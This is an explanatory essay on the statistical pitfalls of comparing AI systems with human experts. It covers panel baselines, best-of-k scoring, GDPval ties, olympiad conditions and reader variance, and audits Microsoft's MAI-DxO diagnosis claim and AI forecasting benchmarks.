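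Real doctors' mistakes are not independent, because some X-rays are hard for everyone. Suppose all five doctors misread the same 15% of the X-rays, and each doctor is right on 94% of the others. Each doctor is still 80% accurate, but the panel is now only 85% accurate and the AI beats it. Researchers therefore can't work out a panel's score from the average doctor's score. They have to combine the doctors' actual answers case by case, which is easy if every doctor read the same cases.

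The right human comparison depends on who makes the decision in practice. If one radiologist reads each scan, the average radiologist is a fair comparison. In Britain two people read each screening mammogram, so an AI meant to replace both would have to match their joint decision. Panels can also overstate human performance, as SuperGLUE's majority votes probably did.

### One attempt against several

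Best-of-*k* scoring counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the score is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An AI that succeeds in 30% of attempts scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, when it gets five attempts and only the best one counts. A person who succeeds in 40% of attempts but is allowed only one scores 40%, about half the AI's score, but would score 92% with five.

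The formula gives the most that repetition could add. If the AI always solved 30% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its best-of-5 score would still be 30%. Real scores can fall well below the formula's figure, as they did on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts would have given 96%, so most of its failures were on tasks where trying again didn't help. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so further attempts solved nearly all the tasks it had failed the first time.

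Best-of-*k* is a legitimate measure when something other than the answer key can pick out the right attempt. For example, software can check every step of a formal proof. An internal version of GPT-5.5 found a proof about Ramsey numbers, a topic in combinatorics, and the proof-checking program Lean later verified it. The number of failed attempts before it doesn't affect whether it is correct. But if an AI gives five different diagnoses for a patient, no program can tell the doctor which is right, so the relevant score is the accuracy of the one diagnosis that the AI or the doctor settles on.

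An imperfect check gives a success rate somewhere in between. Suppose the AI that succeeds in 30% of attempts uses a check that accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If it submits the first answer that passes within five attempts, it will be right on 73% of tasks, compared with 83% with a perfect check. On another 17%, it will submit a wrong answer that looks verified.

Checking the AI's work also takes time, and on office work it can use up most of the time the AI saves. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks that professionals had drawn from their own work, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals, and graders preferred its work 39% of the time. The team estimated that a professional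 who kept asking GPT-5 until its work was good enough would finish only 1.39 times as fast as one working alone. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, the professional would take more than twice as long as without it. These estimates somewhat understate the models' usefulness, because people would improve their instructions and review faster with practice.

A model can also choose which attempt to submit. In one GDPval experiment, GPT-5 made four attempts at each task and a second copy of GPT-5 picked one. Comparing that attempt with one professional's work is fair because the second copy chose without consulting the graders, but the AI's cost should include the extra attempts.

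### How GDPval counts ties

GDPval's human-graded results cover 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and can call a tie. OpenAI's headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. The table uses the results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which gives two figures for each model. The ties and losses are calculated from those figures, and the last column counts a tie as half a win.

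| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67% |

OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as performing "at or above a human expert level" because it won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with professionals. By the same measure, the professionals scored 50.2%. The two figures add up to 121% because each tie counts for both sides. With 21.1% of comparisons tied, two equal sides would each score 60.6%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was therefore about ten points above parity, rather than the 21 points a reader might infer by taking 50% as parity.

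Counting only wins would mislead in the other direction. GPT-5.2 Thinking lost only 29.1% of the time, but its 49.8% win rate looks like a narrow defeat. Counting a tie as half a win avoids both problems, and the results are close to those OpenAI got when it allowed no ties (37.1%, 61.0% and 67.6%).

Models have since moved further ahead. OpenAI reported 83.0% wins or ties for GPT-5.4. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't separate wins from ties. The Decoder reported 70.8% wins and 69.2% ties for GPT-5.4, which can't be right because they add up to more than 100%. Still, the professionals beat GPT-5.5 in only 15.1% of comparisons, so they could have been ahead overall only if about 70% were ties, far more than for any model in the table. GPT-5.5 was therefore almost certainly better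 on these tasks, but its margin is unknown. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives no GDPval score.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Counting ties raises GPT-5.2 Thinking's score by 21 points.

Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts regrade comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of the new ratings favoured the model's work. If such disagreements are random, they pull results towards an even split, which makes whichever side is behind look better than it is. This usually helped the models in 2025, but it now helps the professionals.

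### What an olympiad medal means

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and worked within the students' time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs.

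The mathematician Terence Tao warned on Mastodon that month that such results depend heavily on the conditions. He imagined changing the rules for a national team of six students. Their leader might give them days instead of hours, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, let them use computers and textbooks, or have all six work together on one problem. The leader might also submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every proof, but Tao thought that a team that couldn't reliably win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these. He advised caution in comparing AI systems with the students, or with each other, unless someone other than the competitors had set the test conditions.

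The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports Tao's point. If each of six students independently has a 30% chance of solving a problem, a leader who can pick the best solution will have a correct one 88% of the time. Silent withdrawal inflates the apparent success rate across teams. If ten companies try and only the two that succeed announce it, the public sees a success rate of 100%.

The two companies gave their models the same amount of time as the students, but a time limit restricts a machine less. Google's model explored many lines of reasoning in parallel, and Google also gave it worked solutions and general hints about olympiad problems. A system that follows 100 lines of reasoning for four and a half hours does 450 hours of work. The medal is therefore a poor measure of how a model compares with one student working alone. The evidence that AI could produce correct proofs within an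 afternoon still holds, because the graders checked the proofs themselves. AI has since moved far beyond olympiad problems. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

### A baseline from the best expert

Some researchers choose units that favour people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. The model or human expert decides what to try, and the same separate AI writes and runs the code for everyone. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. The main score is a compute multiplier. A model scores 2x if it needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result that takes the human baseline 40.

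Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They ran each model six times per task and averaged the multipliers. Their method therefore compares a model's average result with the best result from two or more experts.

Suppose three experts attempt a task, and one standard deviation in expert efficiency is a factor of two. The best of the three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above a typical expert, or about 1.8 times as efficient. A model exactly as good as the typical expert would then score about 0.56x relative to the best of the three and appear well behind.

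The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3x (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat even the best experts. The choice of baseline matters more for weaker models. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84x, slightly behind the best experts, but it may well have been ahead of a typical expert.

Other conditions also helped the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5, so about 32 attempts by the model would cost the same as one by an expert. Keeping the best of those 32 would be legitimate, because it could be chosen by its score on a validation set that is separate from the final test. But the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, and the tasks gave quicker and clearer feedback than most research.

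To calculate the interval, the researchers resampled the tasks and the model's runs, but not the experts. Since different tasks had different experts, resampling tasks probably captures some of the chance variation in which experts took part. In most medical reader studies, the same few doctors read all the cases, so resampling cases doesn't capture this variation.

### Counting readers as well as cases

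Suppose four radiologists read the same 1,000 scans and get 70%, 78%, 82% and 90% right, an average of 80%. An AI gets 86%. If the researchers account only for chance in which scans they used, the margin of error on the radiologists' average is at most about 2.5 points, and the AI appears clearly better.

But a different four radiologists might have scored much higher or lower on average. The four scores have a standard deviation of 8.3 points, so their average has a standard error of 8.3/√4, or about 4.2. With only four readers, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from 67% to 93%. The AI's 86% is well inside that interval. Adding another 10,000 scans would hardly narrow it, whereas 16 radiologists with the same spread would narrow it to between about 76% and 84%.

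In symbols, the variance of the readers' average is roughly

(variance between readers) / *R* + (variance between cases) / *C*,

where *R* is the number of readers and *C* the number of cases. More cases shrink only the second term. The first, which most published intervals leave out, matters a great deal in the common situation of fewer than ten readers, as Oakden-Rayner and Palmer point out.

CheXNet's reported win over four radiologists shows the effect. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer accounted for variation among readers as well as cases, the interval around the radiologists' AUC of 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) included CheXNet's 0.77. The test set also had only about 60 cases of pneumonia, so the margin of error on CheXNet's AUC, by a standard formula, is about 0.07 either way. The data are compatible with CheXNet being considerably better than radiologists in general, or somewhat worse.

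Ignoring variation among human readers when calculating uncertainty makes any gap between them and AI look more certain, whichever side is ahead. This has mostly helped AI because published comparisons often report that AI did better.

Repeated grading can create the same false precision. For its charts, the GDPval team ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, which gives 1,980 comparisons over 220 tasks. The margin of error for a score near 50% is somewhere between about two points, if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and nearly seven, if the nine comparisons on each task always came out the same.

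### "No significant difference" and equivalence

A non-significant difference does not prove equality, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and doctors 85%. If a study tests each side on 50 separate cases and finds roughly those scores, the five-point gap will be far from significant. With 2,000 cases each, it would be highly significant. A team that treats "not significant" as "equal" is therefore more likely to announce parity if it runs a smaller study. Microsoft's 2018 definition of parity in translation had this weakness.

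An equivalence test works like a test of noninferiority, but in both directions. If researchers decide that a gap of five percentage points would be too small to matter, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. They use a 90% interval because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. In the study with 50 cases each, the interval runs from about −17 to +7, so the researchers could not claim equivalence. If both sides were 85% accurate, they would need roughly 870 cases each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

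Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that their knee-scan study, which found no significant difference between the AI and doctors in detecting abnormalities, had few readers and cases. In Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's re-analysis, the AI's AUC was 0.016 below the doctors'. The intervals were 0.895 to 0.980 for the AI and 0.937 to 0.969 for the doctors. If the two estimates were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from the AI being 0.054 worse to 0.022 better, which narrowly fails to show equivalence within 0.05. This calculation is rough because both sides read the same scans, but the data don't support a claim that the AI and doctors were equally good.

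### The best of many entries

When many systems take the same test, the top scorer is probably lucky as well as good. Suppose 20 systems are each truly 80% accurate, the same as the average person, and each answers 100 questions. Their scores will vary with a standard deviation of four points, and the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. That system will appear to beat the human average by seven points, even though it is no more accurate. With 2,500 questions the best would score only about 81.5%, so this artifact, unlike most others, shrinks as the test gets longer.

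When many AI systems are compared with people, one may appear significantly better by luck unless the significance tests allow for the number of systems. If each of 20 systems has a 2.5% chance of this, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that it will happen to at least one. Forecasting leaderboards with many entrants have the same problem.

Selection can also happen before a score is published. The scores on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page are the highest that each model achieved at any effort level, the setting for how much it reasons before answering. If more reasoning really helps, choosing the best setting is fair, because users can choose it too. But when several settings are about equally good, the highest score includes some luck. The problem is larger when developers try dozens of prompts or model versions on the test questions and report the best result.

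The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and measure it on another. In the example, the organisers could rank the 20 systems on the first 50 questions and score only the leader on the other 50. Its expected score would then be 80%, the same as the average person's.

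## An audit of a claim that AI outdiagnoses physicians

In June 2025, Microsoft announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that its AI system could correctly diagnose up to 85% of a set of difficult medical cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The gap is real and very large, but the physicians worked under several handicaps, so the result supports a narrower claim than the announcement suggests.

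### The benchmark and the AI system

The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes puzzling cases from Massachusetts General Hospital along with the eventual diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of these cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into a simulation. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request.

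If someone orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. An early version answered "Not Available" instead, which hinted that the request was off track. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight, and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. But made-up results can confirm a correct suspicion. In one published transcript, the AI suspected Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition, and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays. The Gatekeeper invented both results, and they matched the findings the AI had listed as supporting that diagnosis. Such confirmation helps whichever side thinks of the right disease more often, so it may have widened the gap. Rescoring only the cases that someone could solve from real findings would measure the effect.

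OpenAI's o3 model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. Since o3 also powered Microsoft's best system, its grading might have been biased towards its own answers. Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from doctors. They disagreed with o3's grading on only five, and in four of those it was too strict, so the grading probably had little effect on the gap.

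Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third vetoes expensive tests that would add little. The researchers charged both the system and the physicians $300 per simulated visit, plus the price of each test on a US health system's price list.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
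|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO was more accurate and cheaper than the physicians. That is true of the version with a budget, but the version that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much as the physicians.

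The AI scores in the table cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. On those 56, MAI-DxO scored 83.9%, which is 64 percentage points higher than the physicians. The journal published most of those cases after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gap.

### The 21 physicians

Seventeen of the physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They practised in the US or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Each diagnosed an average of 36 cases, in random order. They averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. The most accurate physician got 41% of cases right.

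The table lists the main choices that could have biased the comparison. It gives a rough estimate of how large each bias could be, except for several choices where nobody has the data to make one.

| Choice | Side it favours | Likely size | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only generalists took part | AI | Unknown, possibly large | Give each case to specialists in its field |
| No search engines or other outside sources | AI | About 8 to 11 points | Use cases whose answers aren't online |
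| Each doctor worked alone | AI | Unknown | Score the doctors' most common answer to each case |
| Typed chat | AI | Probably small | Let half the doctors, chosen at random, question a person instead |
| Doctors asked to finish as many cases as possible | AI | Unknown | Give some doctors fewer cases, at random |
| Only difficult cases | Probably AI | Unknown | Use consecutive patients from ordinary clinics |
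| AI scored on more cases than the doctors | Doctors | A few points | Compare scores on the same 56 cases |

The physicians had no time limit, which avoids one common bias. But asking them to complete as many cases as possible may have encouraged them to hurry.

### How much the search ban mattered

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. Their reason was that the original cases are online, so a physician could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries. King and Nori give a different reason, which is that the ban allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance". The first reason is good, but the ban still took away tools that doctors use every day.

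An earlier Google study gives an idea of how much those tools help. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues gave 20 American internists 302 cases from the same journal series. The internists first listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help, then tried again with either an AI or search engines and standard references.

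| | Without help | With search and references |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 33.6% | 44.5% |

These gains of 8 and 11 points may overstate the value of looking things up. The internists spent about seven more minutes per case on the second attempt, and some may have come across the published answer. The unaided figures also seem to include lists from the AI half of the experiment, which were worse to begin with.

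Adding 11 points would raise the average score of Microsoft's physicians to about 31% and the best physician's score to about 52%, compared with 84% for the AI. The ban therefore exaggerated the AI's lead but can't account for most of it.

The Google study also provides a rough check on whether the chat format lowered physicians' scores. Its internists read the whole case description at once, and their first diagnosis was right 15.9% of the time, no better than the 19.9% of Microsoft's physicians, who had to type their questions. The comparison is imperfect because the internists couldn't order more tests and the grading differed, but it suggests that the physicians scored badly mainly because the cases were hard. Microsoft's physicians also made one request at a time, while the AI could make several at once, but MAI-DxO still scored 83.9% when limited to one.

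A better test would rely on cases whose answers are not yet online. Microsoft ran MAI-DxO on one case on the day the journal published it. If the journal agreed to share cases a few days early, doctors could use their usual references without any risk of finding the answers.

### Specialists, teams and ordinary patients

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists might refer patients like these to specialists, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with a hospital's whole team. Their study has no data on specialists, so it can't show how much of the 64-point gap would remain against them.

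A small study of prenatal diagnosis shows how much the choice of doctor can matter. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, an attending physician (a fully qualified hospital doctor) scored 80%, below all three language models tested. A more senior chief physician outscored the models, especially on questions that required reasoning. Two people are too few to measure the effect of seniority, but a study that tested only one of them could have found the models better or worse than physicians, depending on which one it tested.

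Microsoft already has the data to estimate part of the benefit of teamwork. The physicians gave 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or about 14 per case. Suppose four of 14 doctors name the right disease and the other ten each name a different wrong one. Only 29% of the doctors are right, but the group's most common answer is correct. Comparing the 85.5% version of MAI-DxO with the physicians' most common answers would be fairer, because that version also combines several attempts.

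None of the patients in these cases was healthy or had a minor illness, so the study couldn't measure how often the AI or the physicians would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. An AI that is quick to suspect rare diseases could do very well on these cases but cause a lot of needless worry and testing in a family doctor's clinic.

### CaBot and the journal's own experts

Each case in the journal series includes a discussion by an expert physician, who works through the possible diagnoses in front of colleagues. These experts are a much stronger comparison group than generalists without references. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built an AI system called CaBot to write the same kind of discussion. They then showed five internal medicine physicians 31 pairs of texts, one in each pair by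 CaBot and the other by the journal's expert, and asked which was which.

The physicians correctly identified which text was CaBot's and which was the expert's only 26% of the time. Buckley and colleagues conclude that they couldn't distinguish the two, but people guessing at random should be right about half the time. The physicians apparently noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. One thought CaBot's text had "Human speech patterns" and the expert's had "AI speech patterns".

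The researchers calculated their 95% interval, 17% to 38%, as if the 62 texts had been judged separately. But deciding which text in a pair is by the AI also determines the label of the other, so there were only 31 decisions. Counting 31 decisions widens the interval to roughly 14% to 43%, which is still below 50%.

This part of the study shows that CaBot can imitate experts, which the researchers designed it to do. For each case, they gave it two expert discussions of similar cases and told it to copy their style. They had also refined it using physicians' feedback on nine other cases.

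The physicians also rated the texts on 22 of the cases, still without knowing who wrote them. They preferred CaBot's for the overall quality of the diagnoses, the reasons for them, the citations and how engaging the text was. This is better evidence of ability, though it has weaknesses:

- Three of the five judges were residents, doctors still in specialist training, and might have missed errors that a specialist would notice.
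- CaBot could make up to 25 searches of a database with 1.6 million article abstracts, which gave it an advantage on citations.
- The researchers left out cases in which the expert had presented figures or tables, so the comparison covers only discussions that work as plain text.
- The ratings measure how convincing a discussion is, which is not the same as whether its diagnosis is right.

A stronger test would put the AI's and the physicians' texts into the same format, have specialists in each field judge them, and report separately how often each side named the right disease.

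Buckley and colleagues also tried a later version of CaBot on referral letters for 72 patients whom earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. They report in the abstract that it identified the working diagnosis in 69%, but an answer counted as correct if it named the right broad category of disease. Only 26 of the patients had since been diagnosed through a full evaluation. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13 of those 26, and ranked it first for 12. No doctors attempted the same letters, so these results can't show whether CaBot did better than doctors would have.

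### Doctors with references, and real patients

Later evidence comes closer to normal practice. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) first reported a set of experiments in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and *Science* published the final version in April 2026. In one experiment, OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the records of real emergency patients in Boston. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers did not clean up the records. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had made them, and mostly said they couldn't tell. The table gives the share of the early version's 79 cases in which each list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

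| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

According to epocrates, the final version has 76 cases and similar results at triage, where o1 scored 67.1% and the physicians scored 55.3% and 50.0%. o1's lead over the better physician shrank from 11 points at triage to four at admission, as more information became available. With 79 patients, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and two physicians from one hospital can't represent the profession.

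The task was also narrower than emergency medicine, since the AI and physicians gave second opinions from written records and didn't manage patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to a press release that described AI as beating doctors at emergency room decisions. Fortune also reports Brodeur's remark that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which a score for finding the right diagnosis doesn't penalise.

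Other experiments by Brodeur and colleagues used results from doctors who could search the internet and consult references. On six diagnostic cases, an early version of o1 had a median score of 97%, against 74% for the doctors. The estimated gap was 20 points, with an interval from slightly below zero to 41. The cases had never been made public, so the doctors could search without finding the answers, which avoided the problem that led Microsoft to ban searching.

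On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the AI scored 86% and doctors with references scored 34%. Part of this gap may come from the scoring. According to allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the scheme adds points for each correct item but subtracts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A long answer that lists everything can therefore outscore a shorter one that would be better for the patient. Regrading the same answers with a penalty for unnecessary tests would show how much this affects the gap.

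Evidence also suggests that these scoring schemes are too generous. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of each case. It still earned at least 80% of the available marks on all four diagnostic cases they tested. On recent cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* series, its ten best guesses included the right diagnosis 42% of the time, but its first guess was right only 12% of the time. Microsoft's study accepted only one final diagnosis, so its scores were not inflated by counting ten guesses.

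In the evidence from live appointments, AI and doctors are more evenly matched. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in which doctors could read AMIE's chats with their patients, found that AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors', although AMIE had no access to the patients' medical records.

AI's leads over doctors in these later studies are mostly far smaller than Microsoft's 64 points, so "four times as accurate" is not a general measure of how the two compare. The studies don't show how biased Microsoft's comparison was, because the models, cases and scoring all differed.

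### How others retold the result

King and Nori left out some of the detail from the start. They called the 21 generalists "experts" and wrote that these physicians had attempted the "same tasks" as the AI, although the AI's 85.5% covers 304 cases and the physicians saw at most 56. They did mention that the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or AI.

Fortune (2025) reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed cases "four times as accurately as physicians" and that Microsoft had trained it using the US medical licensing exam. In fact, MAI-DxO works by giving instructions to existing models and involved no new training. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* was more careful, noting that the physicians were generalists who could not search for information or consult anyone.

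A year later, in July 2026, Margondai and colleagues included the result in a review of AI progress. They note that Microsoft tested its own product, that the cases were extreme, and that the generalists had no search engines or colleagues to consult. But their chart lists the result under the heading "AI crossed the expert baseline", and their wording implies that the physicians attempted all 304 cases. The chart gives the AI's score as 82.8%, which appears to be the midpoint between 80% and 85.5% and doesn't match any version in Microsoft's results table. A reader who saw only the chart would think that AI had beaten experts in these diseases, but no such experts took part.

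### The strongest claim the evidence supports

The evidence supports the claim that by mid-2025 an AI system could diagnose difficult published cases far more accurately than generalist physicians working alone, and that letting those physicians use a search engine would probably not have closed the gap. Microsoft's study doesn't show whether the AI was better or worse than specialists or hospital teams, or whether it would do better than physicians with ordinary patients. Newer models are much stronger than o3.

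## AI forecasters against superforecasters

Microsoft barred doctors from searching online because the answers to its test cases were already there. Questions about the future avoid this problem because their answers don't exist yet, so people and AI can both research as much as they like. But researchers have to wait weeks or months for the results. Many have instead tested AI on past events, whose outcomes it may find in a search or have learned in training.

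### Brier scores

Forecasters usually give a probability, and the most common way to score them is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability given to an event and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, that forecast has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so forecasters score better on average when they are honest about their uncertainty. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

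Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that a forecaster who knows only an event's base rate, *b*, has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for a coin flip but 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A score of 0.10 could be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another.

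Easy questions also make differences in skill look smaller, which favours whichever side is worse. Suppose an AI scores 0.20 on hard questions and a human crowd scores 0.15, where lower is better, and both score 0.02 on questions with obvious answers. If 80% of the test is easy, the overall scores are 0.056 and 0.046, so the gap shrinks from 0.05 on the hard questions to 0.01 overall.

### The claims of 2024

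Three papers from 2024 reported that language models had come close to human forecasters or passed them. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues built a system that looks up news before it forecasts. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the system's probabilities were nearly as well calibrated as the crowd's on questions from five forecasting sites. Schoenegger and colleagues compared a combination of 12 language models with a human crowd on 31 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The strongest claim came from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* by Phan and colleagues.

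*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that Schoenegger's team found no statistically significant difference between the models and the crowd on 31 questions. But 31 questions are too few to show that two forecasters are equally good. If the difference in their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question, the margin of error for the average difference is about 0.055. That is more than twice the gap of 0.02 later measured between the best language model and superforecasters on ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares the two.

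A crowd of website users or members of the public is also a weaker standard than a group of superforecasters. In ForecastBench's first results, the superforecasters ranked first and the public's median forecast ranked second, ahead of every language model. About a year later, the public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd, and the superforecasters were still first. A study published then could have found AI better or worse than people depending only on which group it compared AI with.

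Comparisons with a crowd can also be unfair to the AI. In a prediction market, people bet on an event, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. The price reflects new information until the event is settled, while a model without web access has no information from after its training data end. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* therefore compares each model with the last price before its training data end, and uses the final price only as an upper limit on how well the crowd could do.

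### How tests on past events leak the answers

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2025 researchers test a model on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researchers can know the answer in 2025 only if it is no. A model that knows the date of the test can infer the answer without knowing anything about her health.

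Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's data set had resolved early in this way. Scoring 0 instead of 0.25 on all of them would improve a system's Brier score by only about 0.01, which is too little to explain much. In another data set, the share was at least 10%.

Some researchers write the questions after the event, using news reports. News mostly covers things that happened, and questions based on it can be oddly specific. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Such questions often contain clues to the answer. On one data set, even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

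Search engines are a more serious problem. Researchers can restrict a search to pages published before a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. The search engine also uses later data to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

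A model's training data may also cover events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about anything after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They could not rule out that this was a good guess, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. They also acknowledge having no proof that any of these leaks inflated the published results.

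In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) later measured how large the effect of leaky searches can be. They recorded what search services returned while prediction-market questions were still open. After the events, they repeated the same searches for 60 of the questions, using the services' own date filters. The table shows how well Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, forecast from each set of results.

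| Search results | Questions whose answer the results all but gave away | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded before the event | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, searched afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

(The 10% in the first row mostly reflects outcomes that were already clear and mistakes by the language model that checked for leaks.)

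On the full set of 144 questions, the market price scored 0.176. The four models in the main comparison did worse, scoring between 0.217 and 0.244 with only the search results recorded before the event. Searches that leaked later information could have made a model that does worse than the market appear to beat it easily.

The models in this test used a simple set-up, while the traders they lost to could read anything. Tao and colleagues had a language model examine cases where the models did much worse than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the searches had missed as to misreading. Switching the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four models' scores differed by only 0.027. A poor search tool can therefore make AI look worse than it is.

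*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests models on past events. With full access to search, the best models did about as well as the market on 54 questions. Without search, every model did worse than the market. Better research would explain the difference, but any information from after the forecast date that appeared in the search results would also have raised the models' scores without changing the market's.

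### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench avoids these leaks by using only questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, issues 500 new questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two types of question. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average in a 30-day period two to three months ahead. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

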